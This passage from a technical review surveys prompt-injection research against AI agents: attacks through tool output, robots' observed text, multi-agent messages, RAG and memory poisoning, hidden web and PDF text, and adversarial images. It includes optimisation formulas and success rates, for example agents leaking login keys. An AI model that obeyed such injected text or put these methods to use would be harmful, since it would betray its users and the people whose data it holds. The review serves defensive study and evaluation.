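| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7, one of the ten models tested, stayed near zero in both columns.

Two things change between the columns: the agent is now waiting for information, and the attack arrives by another route. Sehwag and colleagues also put the attack in ordinary tool output after the agent had asked its question, which separates the two:

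$$\underbrace{A_{\text{answer}} - A_{\text{tool}}}_{\text{whole gap}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{tool, asking}} - A_{\text{tool}})}_{\text{effect of asking}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{answer}} - A_{\text{tool, asking}})}_{\text{effect of the route}}$$

Here A is the attack success rate in each condition. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking accounts for only about 2.6 of the roughly 23 percentage points in the whole gap. On some models, including DeepSeek V3.2, asking made attacks through tool output less successful. The route matters more than asking, probably because the agent requested the answer and expects to act on it.

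The test assumes that an outsider can alter the answer. That is possible if an email assistant asks its question in an email thread, where anyone on the thread could reply, but not if an employee answers in the assistant's own window. The attacks were fixed and each task lacked only one detail, so attacks could succeed more often in longer exchanges with an attacker who adapts. A filter that removed suspicious passages cut the rate for Gemini 3 Flash from 35.7% to 27.0%, and restricting the agent's tools cut it to 23.9%.

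*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, August 2026) compared a direct attack in a robot's task instruction with an indirect one in text the robot observes, such as a notice on a kitchen counter. The study used one model, GPT-4o-mini, in a simulated kitchen. The robot's job was to put food in the fridge, and the attacker usually wanted it to break a mug and an egg. The researchers gave the observed text straight to the model, so they didn't test whether the robot could have read it correctly through a camera.

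Their ASR is the average share of the attacker's actions that the robot completed, so breaking only the mug counts as 50%. Each figure below comes from five runs.

| How the attacker framed the text | Observed | In the task instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 20% | 50% |
| Claimed system override | 50% | 50% |
| Notice that the objects were contaminated | 70% | 60% |
| Text formatted as robot commands | 70% | 60% |
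| False report that the fridge was broken | 20% | 0% |

The robot followed a plain instruction less often when it came from the surroundings, but three of the framings nearly eliminated this difference. Each figure comes from five runs of two actions, so a ten-point gap represents a single action. The data can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

The gap returned when the attacker had a harder goal, which was to make the robot pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door. Across three framings, the average attack success rate for observed text fell from 63% to 15%, while attacks in the task instruction still averaged 45%. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the gap to the robot's planner, which they say reads the task instruction but not the observed text. However, they also report that the planner turned observed text into subtasks in three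 of five runs, so the cause remains unclear.

### How attacks spread between agents

The same study tested two robots, Alice and Bob, controlled through a single model call that contained both robots' observations. Bob took at least one harmful action in each of the five runs where the attacker's text appeared only in Alice's observations, but Alice never took one when the text appeared only in Bob's.

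In a single call, the model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, so Nagaraja and colleagues can't be right that it has already chosen Alice's action before it encounters Bob's observations. In another of their results, Bob still did most of the harmful work when both robots received the text. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the model may just give extra jobs to the second robot.

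Giving each robot its own model call stopped the spread in all five runs, while the shared call led to three infections in five runs. Alice still completed half of the attacker's actions on average. A more carefully written text then got through the robots' shared memory and led Bob to act in one of five runs.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, give a broader threat model for multi-agent systems. They built a system of six agents that analyses financial documents, including an orchestrator that assigns the work and combines the results. They tried 50 attack texts for each of 14 routes, which they call vectors.

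| Where the attack acts | Vectors and success rates | Average | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Overriding instructions 22%, posing as a system message 18%, redefining the task 16% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | Poisoned documents 48%, responses from outside services 44%, tool descriptions and parameters 42%, changed output formats 38% | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | Poisoned replies 36%, imitated system format 34%, flooding the context 28%, misdirected delegation 26% | 31% | 1.2% |
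| The orchestrator's decisions | Wrong routing 32%, corrupted combination of results 28%, preventing a stop 24% | 28% | 3.4% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers revised attack texts that failed in early rounds, ran every test on three models from 2024 and reported the highest rate of the three. They don't say whether the tests of messages between agents began with an agent that was already compromised. If they did, an outsider would need the tool output and then the message to succeed, which at rates of 43% and 31% would happen about 13% of the time.

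The paper's four defences are signed messages, filters between agents, limits on each agent's tools and a monitor for unusual communication. The paper reports that combining them cuts the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but weighting the averages in its table by the number of vectors gives 3.2%.

It is harder to accept that signing messages alone cut attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%, supposedly because an attacker can't forge a signature. A signature only shows which agent sent a message, and an agent fooled by a poisoned document would still sign its misleading reply.

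Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, put a filter at each handoff instead, including those from the user, the tools and the shared memory. The filter turns each sentence s of a text t into an embedding e(s) and compares it with the embeddings of 20 known attack phrases b:

$$\text{risk}(t) = \max_{s,\,b}\ \cos\big(e(s), e(b)\big)$$

The cosine is close to 1 when two sentences have similar meanings. ChannelGuard blocks the text if the risk is at least 0.60, and keeps only the first two sentences if it is between 0.42 and 0.60. The researchers used a mock tool and counted an attack as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer.

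The filter on tool outputs blocked all 30 attacks on each of five models. However, four of the models resisted all 30 without it, and the fifth, a small Qwen model, failed only twice. The clear gains were against instructions in the user's own message, where the attack success rate fell from 80% to 3% on Qwen and from 77% to 10% on Llama 3.1 8B. The drop on GPT-5, from 33% to 17%, was not statistically significant.

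The filter did little against reworded attacks. Their attack success rate stayed at 67% on GPT-5 and 57% on Llama, and fell only from 63% to 60% on Qwen. Two of the filters never blocked anything at the normal setting. Of eight findings from commercial models that were retested on the two open models, four didn't hold.

The ChannelGuard paper's record of what stopped each attack may be more useful than the filter itself. Without ChannelGuard, GPT-5 let through none of 90 attacks in tool outputs and memory, but Microsoft Azure's content filter had stopped 54 of them. A company that moved the same application to a provider without such a filter could lose that protection, and it could not have foreseen this from its earlier attack success rate of zero.

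### Marking untrusted text as tool content

OpenAI's published ranking gives tool outputs no authority, which suggests a simple defence. A developer could present untrusted text to a model as the result of a tool call, even though no tool was involved. Gros and Gleave (2026) expected this to help, but found in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* that it often made things worse.

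The researchers tested seven models as judges of other models' answers. The attacker writes the answer and wants a good verdict. For each model and prompt layout, another model searched for attacks that would work on many questions, and the researchers tried the best ones on new questions. Of 60 comparisons with and without the mock tool call, 29 showed a higher attack success rate with it, one showed a lower rate and 30 were inconclusive.

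The effect was strongest in marking school mathematics. When warned not to trust the answer, GPT-5.4 let through 2% of the attacks if the answer was in the user's message, and 63% if the answer was in a mock tool result and the warning also appeared in the tool's description. Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn in training to treat tool results as facts. Many of the attacks did claim that the answer had already been verified. A ranking of instructions doesn't cover this case well, because a model can ignore a tool's instructions and still accept its false statements as true.

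These results show that developers can't assume the label protects them. They come from marking tasks, so they don't show that an agent would take more harmful actions if developers labelled text this way. In the mathematics task, a plain warning in the system prompt worked better than the label for GPT-5.4, cutting the attack success rate from 43% to 2%, though it helped some other models much less.

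### Checking permissions outside the model

Defenders' other response is to accept that an attacker will sometimes persuade the model, and to limit what the model can then do. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes between giving an agent a tool and authorising a particular use of it. An agent that handles refunds needs a refund tool, but it shouldn't be able to send any amount to any account.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All of them limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in a call, such as the amount or the recipient, against a policy before running it. Developers can add such a check.

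ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own version, is ordinary code between the model and its tools. It refuses a call if the tool isn't on the operator's list, a restricted value such as an account number isn't on an approved list, a payment is over the limit, a required key for preventing duplicates is missing, or the call causes an error. The operator, not the model, must set the policy, because an attacker who can influence the model could otherwise influence the policy.

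In one test, a compromised model issued a call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain ran the call, and ScopeGate refused an identical one. None of 48 prepared attempts to bypass the check succeeded. An attacking model then had 40 rounds to learn from the reasons for each refusal, and all 29 unauthorised calls it produced failed. If those calls were independent, the result would still be consistent with a true bypass rate of up to about 10%. The check can also have bugs, and an early version accepted a payment whose amount was not a number.

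Two models in a simulated payment service each attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten of their trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. The attack success rate is therefore 100% if success means that the model makes the call and 0% if it means that the money moves.

Limiting the list of tools is a weaker protection. In Paul and Nandy's system, it only reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 34%, since an agent can still misuse the tools it needs. In a small pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), the attack success rate fell from 15% to zero over 108 runs, mainly because the tools the attacker wanted were usually unavailable. But a model chose which tools to offer, and in a separate test, a poisoned description led one such model to offer the attacker's tool in all 39 tasks.

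Checking values works best when the operator can list the acceptable ones in advance. A rule that the email assistant may write only to approved addresses would stop an injected email from making the assistant send a confidential message to a stranger. It would not prevent the hidden deadline in the competition, because an email assistant is supposed to be able to mark messages as read.

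## Retrieved documents and stored memory

Many tests of prompt injection put the attacker's text where the agent is certain to read it. An attacker who publishes a web page or adds a file to a company's document library can't be sure the agent will see it, because software first picks the few passages the model will read. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, it can save a passage it reads once and read it again weeks later.

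### Getting selected, then having an effect

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a model answer questions using a collection of documents. When someone adds a document to the collection, software splits it into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts it in the same way. The software ranks the chunks by their similarity to the question, usually by cosine, and copies the top k into the prompt. Some systems also count the words each chunk shares with the question.

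Suppose an attacker adds one poisoned chunk p to the collection. For a question q, it reaches the prompt if

$$\cos\big(e(q), e(p)\big) > \cos\big(e(q), e(c_k)\big)$$

where e gives the embedding and c<sub>k</sub> is the k-th most similar of the clean chunks. The text then still has to work on the model, which must either believe it or obey it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{selected}) \times P(\text{effective} \mid \text{selected})$$

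Suppose the office email assistant also uses a library of supplier documents to answer questions, and two outsiders each get a document into that library. One document imitates a common question about delivery times and gives a false answer. The software selects it for 60% of such questions, and the model repeats the false answer in half of those cases, so the attack succeeds for 30% of such questions. The other document hides a forceful instruction in unrelated text. The software selects it for 1% of questions, and the model follows the instruction in 90% of those cases, so the attack succeeds for 0.9% of questions.

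An evaluation that pasted both texts straight into the prompt would yield 50% and 90%. Because it would measure only P(effective | selected), it would rank the less dangerous document as the worse threat. Some studies measure only selection instead. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) examines which poisoned documents enter the retrieved set, not what the model does with them.

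### PoisonedRAG and later attacks

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) set out both conditions early on. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds texts to the collection. The attacker can't read the collection or query the model, and in the black-box version can't access the retrieval software either. Each text has one part that resembles the question, so that it is retrieved, and another that supports the false answer. With five such texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million, the model gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions.

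The number of poisoned texts matters a great deal. If the software retrieves five chunks, five poisoned texts can fill all five places, leaving the model no correct text to read. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a 58% success rate for the same method with a single text on Llama 2 7B, though the choice of model may explain part of the drop. Later attacks, including those in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *ToxicRAG* (2026), use only one text per question.

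Many attacks also assume that the poisoned passage stays in one piece and that the user types the expected question. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that both assumptions inflate the results. Splitting a long document can cut the poisoned passage in two, and even a slight rewording of the question can halve an attack's success. They then trained a model to write passages that survive both, and these passages were up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at planting false answers. A company that tests its system only with the older attacks could therefore see low success rates and wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

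Chang and colleagues tested how often hidden instructions are retrieved, using 11 public document collections with 100 questions each and adding one malicious text per question. The instruction alone never reached the top five results in any collection. They then put a short string in front of it, chosen by automated search to raise the text's similarity to the question. Five to ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval in seven collections. Harder collections needed about 15 tokens, and retrieval rates there typically exceeded 80%.

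The size of the collection, from 26,000 documents to 8.8 million, made no visible difference, but competition from clean documents did. In one large collection, the fifth-best clean document had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. An attacker should therefore find it easiest to poison questions that the existing documents answer badly. Rival attackers also compete for the same places, so success rates for a lone attacker can mislead, according to recent benchmarks cited in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026).

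Searching for a string costs as little as $0.21 per question, but it can take 150,000 calls to the embedding model. As with a seed search on a copied model, the attacker makes these attempts outside the target system, so the target's logs would show only one document. The attacker has to guess the user's question and should know which embedding model the target uses, because strings built on a small Qwen model were selected only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model.

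Chang and colleagues also tested whole attacks. In one, a user asked a team of GPT-4o agents to summarise emails on a common topic, and a single poisoned email made the agents send out the user's login keys in over 80% of trials. The attack could succeed only if the system selected the poisoned email, so this rate is better evidence of practical danger than a similar figure from a test that places the email in the prompt.

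### False content and web search

A poisoned document can contain false content, which corrupts the answer, or hidden instructions, which redirect the task as instructions in any other tool output would. False content is harder to filter because it need not look unusual. In a supplier's brochure, a wrong delivery date reads much like a right one, but a command addressed to an AI system is out of place.

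*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared misinformation and hidden instructions as attacks on agents that search the web. The researchers wrote 300 test cases, each with a harmless question and one unreliable website, which they always added to the real search results. In a simple design that searches once with the user's exact words, the average attack success rate across 17 models was 73% for misinformation and 55% for hidden instructions. In a "deep research" design that plans several searches, tested on fewer models, the averages were 57% and 10.5%. A model can learn to ignore commands in search results, but it has to rely on some of the facts in them for searching to be useful.

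Checking more sources reduces failures. GPT-4.1 mini failed in about 75% of cases when it could choose how many searches to run, up to three. Requiring three searches cut the failure rate to 50%, and requiring nine cut it to 37%. A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites did little.

Dong and colleagues say their rates describe how susceptible an agent is, not how often it fails in use, because they guaranteed that the hostile page would appear in the search results. The highest rate, 90.5% for GPT-4.1 mini in the simple design, would fall to 1.8% if the hostile page appeared in the results for one question in 50. They also sampled ordinary searches and found that 4.3% of top results came from content farms or similar sites. Most of those pages are presumably low-quality rather than hostile, so 4.3% isn't an estimate of how often hostile pages appear in results.

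Tests on live search tools cover both whether a planted page is retrieved and whether it changes the answer. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) describes how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on a personal website that named him the top hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, while Claude did not. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost nobody had been searching for the topic, so the page had little competition.

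*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a similar pattern. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four tools cited it within a week, but posts on other topics mostly failed. Both cases fit the finding that competition decides which documents are selected. Attacks on well-covered subjects can also succeed, though. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), organised groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to report, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

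*When Search Goes Wrong* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) reverses the attacker's position by having the tester write the search queries without control over any web page. A specially trained model produced 1,500 innocent-looking queries meant to draw out existing harmful pages, and the researchers sent them to four search models from OpenAI and Google. They detected harmful content in the reply or in a cited page for 80.5% of queries, compared with 11.6% for the best earlier method. In about three-quarters of those cases, the reply was harmless and only a cited page was harmful.

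The 80.5% is therefore mostly a selection rate, and the user achieves it. It matters to a provider worried about sending people to harmful sites, but it is weak evidence of what a website's owner could do to someone else's search. It may also be somewhat high, because Ou and colleagues ran two detectors and counted a case if either one flagged it.

### Text that people don't see

Before a model can read a web page or a PDF, software has to extract the text, and the result can differ from what a person sees. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) explains that extractors keep a web page's words and ignore the styling that controls how they look, so white text on a white background comes through like any other text.

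Saxton tested this in September 2026 with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI systems. The extractor dropped two, one in a code comment and one in an image's description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, though three of them were invisible to a human reader. When asked about the bins in three different ways, Saxton's agents answered correctly and reported the instructions without following any. The test covered one page and one person's system.

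PDFs have a similar gap, because the text that software extracts is stored separately from the instructions for drawing the page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, used this gap in a November experiment with two versions of an algebra quiz. Both looked identical in print, with five problems and an optional challenge, but one had extra material in its text layer, including a sixth problem, a request that the AI solver identify itself, and a request involving a cryptographic signature. Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex and asked for a complete answer sheet.

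Both assistants solved the sixth problem and noted that it wasn't on the printed page. Neither complied with the more suspicious requests. The hidden problem seems to have worked because it looked like part of the assignment rather than a command. It did no harm, and a user who read the answer sheets would have learned about it. The experiment shows that an assistant can recognise hidden text and still let it enlarge the task, but with only one run per assistant for each version, it can't provide a failure rate.

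This gap weakens human review of a document library. An employee who opens a supplier's PDF checks only the displayed page, while the software indexes the extracted text. Hidden words could also make a document more likely to be retrieved without making it look odd. Comparing the extracted text with an image of the page would catch many of these differences.

### One write, many sessions

An agent with memory saves preferences, facts and summaries at the end of a session and retrieves the relevant ones in later sessions. An outsider normally can't write to this store directly. But the agent decides what to save partly from the emails and pages it has read, so an outsider's text can end up there. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving more freely, which helps agents with long tasks, also gives attackers more opportunities.

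*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems against an attacker who could add poisoned text to one tool result in the first session and nothing afterwards. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, then carried out a series of ordinary tasks, starting each with a fresh context plus whatever its memory supplied. Another model had revised the attacker's text beforehand, in practice runs, to suit each memory system.

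| Memory system | Attack worked in the first session | Later tasks in which memory returned the poison | Attack worked when memory returned it | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 93% | 47% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 31% | 30% | 9% |
| Letta | 26% | 72% | 64% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 72% | 29% | 21% |
| Memora | 25% | 93% | 32% | 30% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, so the two-factor account also applies to memory. In every system, the attack succeeded more often in later tasks than in the session where the agent first read the text. An evaluation that stopped after one session would have measured only the lower rate. Unoptimised text instead succeeded more often in the first session (21% to 25%) than later (8% to 21%).

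Poison can also spread within memory. If an agent follows a poisoned note, it may save a new note about what it did, and later sessions can retrieve either. In Letta, 54% of the later tasks that retrieved the optimised poison retrieved one of these new notes, usually together with the original. Deleting the original note may therefore not remove the poison.

These tests began with an empty memory. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations and mixed task types, the share of later tasks affected fell to about 5% or less, and to zero for Letta. But 45% of the runs with Memora still had at least one affected task, because a small chance per task adds up over a long series. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an earlier attack's reported success rate of over 70% on most datasets came largely from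 idealised conditions.

### Memory and the choice of tools

*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether a stored note can change which tools an agent uses. The attacker can talk to the agent or supply text that it processes, but cannot edit the memory database, the system prompt or the tools. The researchers took 36 real tools from each of LangChain and LlamaIndex, and paired each one with a copy that had the same function but was labelled risky. They had the agent store a preference for the risky version, rebuilt the agent so that only its memory carried over, and then gave it an ordinary task.

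With a stored preference for risky tools, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the risky tool in 97% to 100% of cases. They never chose it when they had no stored preference or a harmless one. A stored preference for a faster workflow made them skip or reorder safety steps, such as checking a payment before making it, 53% to 69% of the time. The preference for risky tools still affected their choices after more than 30 rounds, and also after the user asked for safe tools but nobody deleted the stored preference.

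The study's design makes these rates hard to apply to attacks by an outsider. In the examples that Xu and colleagues print, the user sends the harmful preference in a message and asks the agent to save it permanently. The agent is also instructed to follow the user's stored preferences, so when it picks the risky tool, it is largely doing as it was told. The results are good evidence that a stored preference can override a warning label, but they don't measure how often a stranger's email would become a stored preference.

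Two other results help a little with that question. When Xu and colleagues had the agent summarise each conversation before saving it, the harmful preference survived only 61% to 64% of the time, but it worked whenever it survived. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memory corrupted 55% to 67% of responses. It also reports that poison did more damage when it arrived through tool results or other agents than through user input, so the user's message isn't necessarily the most dangerous route into memory.

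Xu and colleagues also tried keeping developers' rules and users' preferences in separate stores, with an instruction that the rules take priority. On LangChain this cut the rate to 3% for Claude and 8% for GPT-5 mini, but only to 64% for Gemini. On LlamaIndex, Gemini still chose the risky tool every time. The models sometimes received both the rule and the preference and followed the preference anyway.

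### What a threat model must add for memory

For an attack through memory, a threat model has to state when the attacker writes the note, how long it lasts and whose later sessions it reaches, in addition to the attacker's goal, knowledge, write access and budget. Timing matters because the attacker may have lost access by the time the note takes effect, as when a company blocks a sender or an employee leaves. How long the note lasts depends on whether notes expire and whether the agent copies them, and whose sessions it reaches depends on whether each user has a separate memory. An evaluation that wipes the memory between test cases excludes this kind of attack, and the paper should state this.

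Suppose an outsider emails an employee's assistant a false rule about paying a supplier. The assistant has a 50% chance of saving the rule, retrieves a saved rule in 20% of the employee's next 100 sessions, and acts on it in 30% of those. One email then affects three sessions on average (0.5 × 100 × 0.2 × 0.3), whereas without memory it could affect only the session in which the assistant reads it. If 40 employees share the memory and use the assistant equally often, the average is 120. To prevent these effects, someone would have to find and delete the saved rule and any copies the assistant had made, because blocking the sender after the first email wouldn't remove them.

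## Images and screenshots

The office email assistant opens attached pictures, so an outsider can reach it through an image as well as through text. An image can contain words, which the model reads much as it reads the email itself. An attacker can also steer the model's reply by making small changes to the pixels that a person would hardly notice.

### From pixels to embeddings

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. The software resizes or crops the picture to suit the model and divides it into small patches. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes two common designs for the next step. In an adapter-based model, an image encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, and an adapter converts those into the kind of embeddings the language model uses for words. An early-fusion model uses a single tokeniser for text and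 images. In both designs, the language model then processes the picture and the text together.

Small changes to an image's pixel values change its embeddings, so an outsider who supplies an image has some of the power of a soft prompt. That power is limited to embeddings that the encoder can produce from an image.

### Readable text and computed pixels

An outsider can attack a model with readable text by getting an image in front of it, without access to the weights. The attack works if the model reads the words and obeys them. Yeo and Choi (2025) tested this on two older models in *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks*. GPT-4o followed the instruction in the image, and Claude 3 followed it only partly. The test was small and the logs were incomplete, so it illustrates the attack but doesn't give a useful success rate.

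Computing pixel changes takes much more knowledge. The attacker has to work out how each pixel value affects the probability of the reply they want, which usually requires the weights of the target model or a similar one.

*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) compared the two methods on agents that shop from screenshots. The agent picks one of five products, and the attacker is a seller who controls one product photo. The figures below show how often the agent picked the attacker's product when it wrote out its reasoning before acting.

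| Model | Unaltered photo | Text written on the photo | Computed pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 43.2% | 93.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 44.0% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 23.9% | 97.7% |

The pixel changes worked far better, but the attacker had the models' weights, which the text attack doesn't require. The text attack also depended more on how the agent worked. When Qwen3-VL gave only an action, without reasoning, text on the photo raised the rate by just four points. Seip and Hein don't consider the text attack realistic in a shop, because human customers would see the words. That objection is weaker for an email attachment that only the assistant opens.

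### How attackers compute the changes

Let x be the original image, δ the changes to its pixel values, t a prompt that the user might type and y<sub>t</sub> the reply the attacker wants to that prompt. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x+\delta,\ t) \qquad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

With the weights, the attacker can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each pixel value to make the wanted replies more likely. The attacker moves every value a small step α in that direction and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit:

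$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \textstyle\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x+\delta,\ t)\big)\Big)$$

They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. The limit ε keeps the image looking normal. Researchers often set it at 8/255 or 16/255 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. At 8/255, a pixel value of 128 on the original 0 to 255 scale can change to anything from 120 to 136.

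The sum over prompts is there because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. An image trained on one question may do nothing when the user asks another. In *Image Hijacks* (2024, first released in 2023), Bailey, Ong and colleagues showed that training on many prompts solves this. They trained images against LLaVA, an early open model that accepts images, using instructions from a public collection of 52,000, and tested them on 1,000 held-out instructions.

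The attacks had four goals: to make the model output a chosen sentence, send the user's text to an attacker's address, answer harmful requests, or respond as if a false statement were true. Each attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. For the first goal, an attack counted as successful only if the output matched the chosen sentence exactly.

The false statement was harder to set up because nobody could write out the right reply to every possible question. Bailey and colleagues instead trained the image to make the model respond as it would to a written instruction stating that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome, so the image acted like a prompt that people could not read.

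### Whether the images work on other models

Most companies don't publish their models' weights, so an attacker would have to build the image on a different model and hope it also works on the target. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested this on more than 40 open models. The images always jailbroke the model they were built on, usually within 500 steps, but had almost no effect on any other. An image built against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

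Image attacks transferred well only when they were developed against several models nearly identical to the target. An attack weakened even when the target was the same model after further training. A judge's score for harmful and useful replies was about 87.5% on the version attacked and fell to about 40% after two more passes through the training data. The score without an attack was about 30%.

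Newer methods have improved jailbreak images only a little. Lin and colleagues built such images using LLaVA, with a loose perturbation limit of 32/255, and tried up to 100 different images for each harmful request. Across three sets of requests, the attack success rate (ASR) was at most 3% on GPT-5, 5% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. Some of these successes may be due more to the repeated tries than to the images, because repeating a plain request also works occasionally.

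Attacks that make a model misread a picture transfer much better. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, took a source picture and tried to make models describe a different, target picture. They used only three public versions of CLIP, an image encoder whose training gives pictures and matching captions similar embeddings. In simplified form, their attack maximises

$$\langle f(x+\delta), f(x')\rangle + \beta\big[\langle f(x+\delta), g(c')\rangle - \langle f(x+\delta), g(c)\rangle\big]$$

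where f and g give the embeddings of images and captions, x′ is the target picture, c′ its caption, c the source's caption and β a weight. The angle brackets measure similarity, so the attack moves the image towards the target picture and its caption and away from its own caption. It also penalises changes that work on one encoder but not the others.

Nie and colleagues never queried the target models while computing the changes. With changes limited to 16/255, the attack worked on an average of 77.1% of images across ten commercial models, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. On six of those models, the average fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 47.7% at 8/255. Much of the attack's success therefore depends on the larger changes.

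An attack counted as a success if a judge model rated the similarity between descriptions of the altered and target pictures above 0.5, so successes may include partial resemblances. However, a separate test supports the result. The altered images cut six models' accuracy on questions about the original pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5 resist the attack. Its attack success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning.

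Misreading an image can be harmful even if the model obeys no hidden command. When Nie and colleagues used commercial models to screen for unsafe pictures, the attack cut the share that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. The attacker in this case is the person who uploads the picture.

The difference probably arises because separately trained models learn to represent a picture's content in similar ways, but each model's own safety training determines whether a picture triggers a forbidden reply. Nie and colleagues found similar internal representations in CLIP and two open models. A high rate of misdescribed images is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could make the same model send an email.

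Attacks that make an agent click on something transfer well only between models from the same family. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) reused their images on models they hadn't attacked directly. The images worked 81% to 94% of the time on models from the same family as the attacked model and 4.5% to 24% of the time on models from other families. In *MissClick* (2026), images meant to direct clicks to a chosen point on the screen transferred between two models only 3.4% of the time in one direction and 8.7% in the other.

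Many companies build products by fine-tuning a public model, and an attacker may need only the public version to attack those products. Seip and Hein found that their images also worked on fine-tuned versions of the models they had attacked. An outsider could realistically use computed pixels against the email assistant if it runs on a fine-tuned public model, but if it runs on a closed commercial model, readable text is probably the better way to give it an instruction.

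### Resizing and compression

Websites and email programs often resize pictures or compress them as JPEG files, which discards fine detail. This can erase small pixel changes, but the effect varies widely. At JPEG quality 75 (lower numbers discard more), Han and colleagues' attack success rate fell from 91.9% to 75.2%, while the untargeted attack in *MissClick*, which counts any wrong click, fell from about 75% to below 21% on one model. Neither team accounted for compression when computing the changes. Han and colleagues had trained their images to work in many page layouts, which may have made them more robust in general.

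An attacker who expects compression can account for it when optimising the attack. In *DRIFT* (2026), which describes an attack on models that control robots, JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, but the rate recovered to 28.7% once the researchers optimised through the compression. The defender can respond by compressing more than the attacker expected. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested images trained to survive qualities from 60 to 95, and the model's accuracy under attack was 60.1% at quality 30 and 76.7% at quality 10. But at quality 20, the protection weakened when the attacker trained for a wider range. Heavy compression also makes small print harder to read, which limits how far a defender can lower the quality.

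In the one direct comparison, resizing weakened an attack less than JPEG compression did. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) altered figures in scientific papers to raise the papers' scores from AI reviewers. One attack kept 89% of its effect after resizing, 82% after JPEG compression and 73% after both.

Some altered images also survive the processing in commercial products. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples submitted through ordinary chat websites, including a panda that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described as a dog. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such images succeed.

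In *MIRAGE* (2026), the defender alters the image. The defender changes photos so that commercial image editors refuse to edit them, and the adversary tries to remove the changes. After ordinary steps such as cropping, compression and screenshots, the protection still worked at least 72% of the time, though the test used only 48 photos.

### An image that waits for a question

Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, designed images that stay inactive until the user raises a topic the attacker has chosen. If an image made the model recommend a stock in reply to every question, users would soon notice. The attacker posts an attractive picture online, and a user downloads it and asks a chatbot about it, perhaps many turns before asking the question that triggers the attack. Dobre and colleagues later adapted the attack to keep working through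 the KV cache after the image is removed.

Their objective has two parts:

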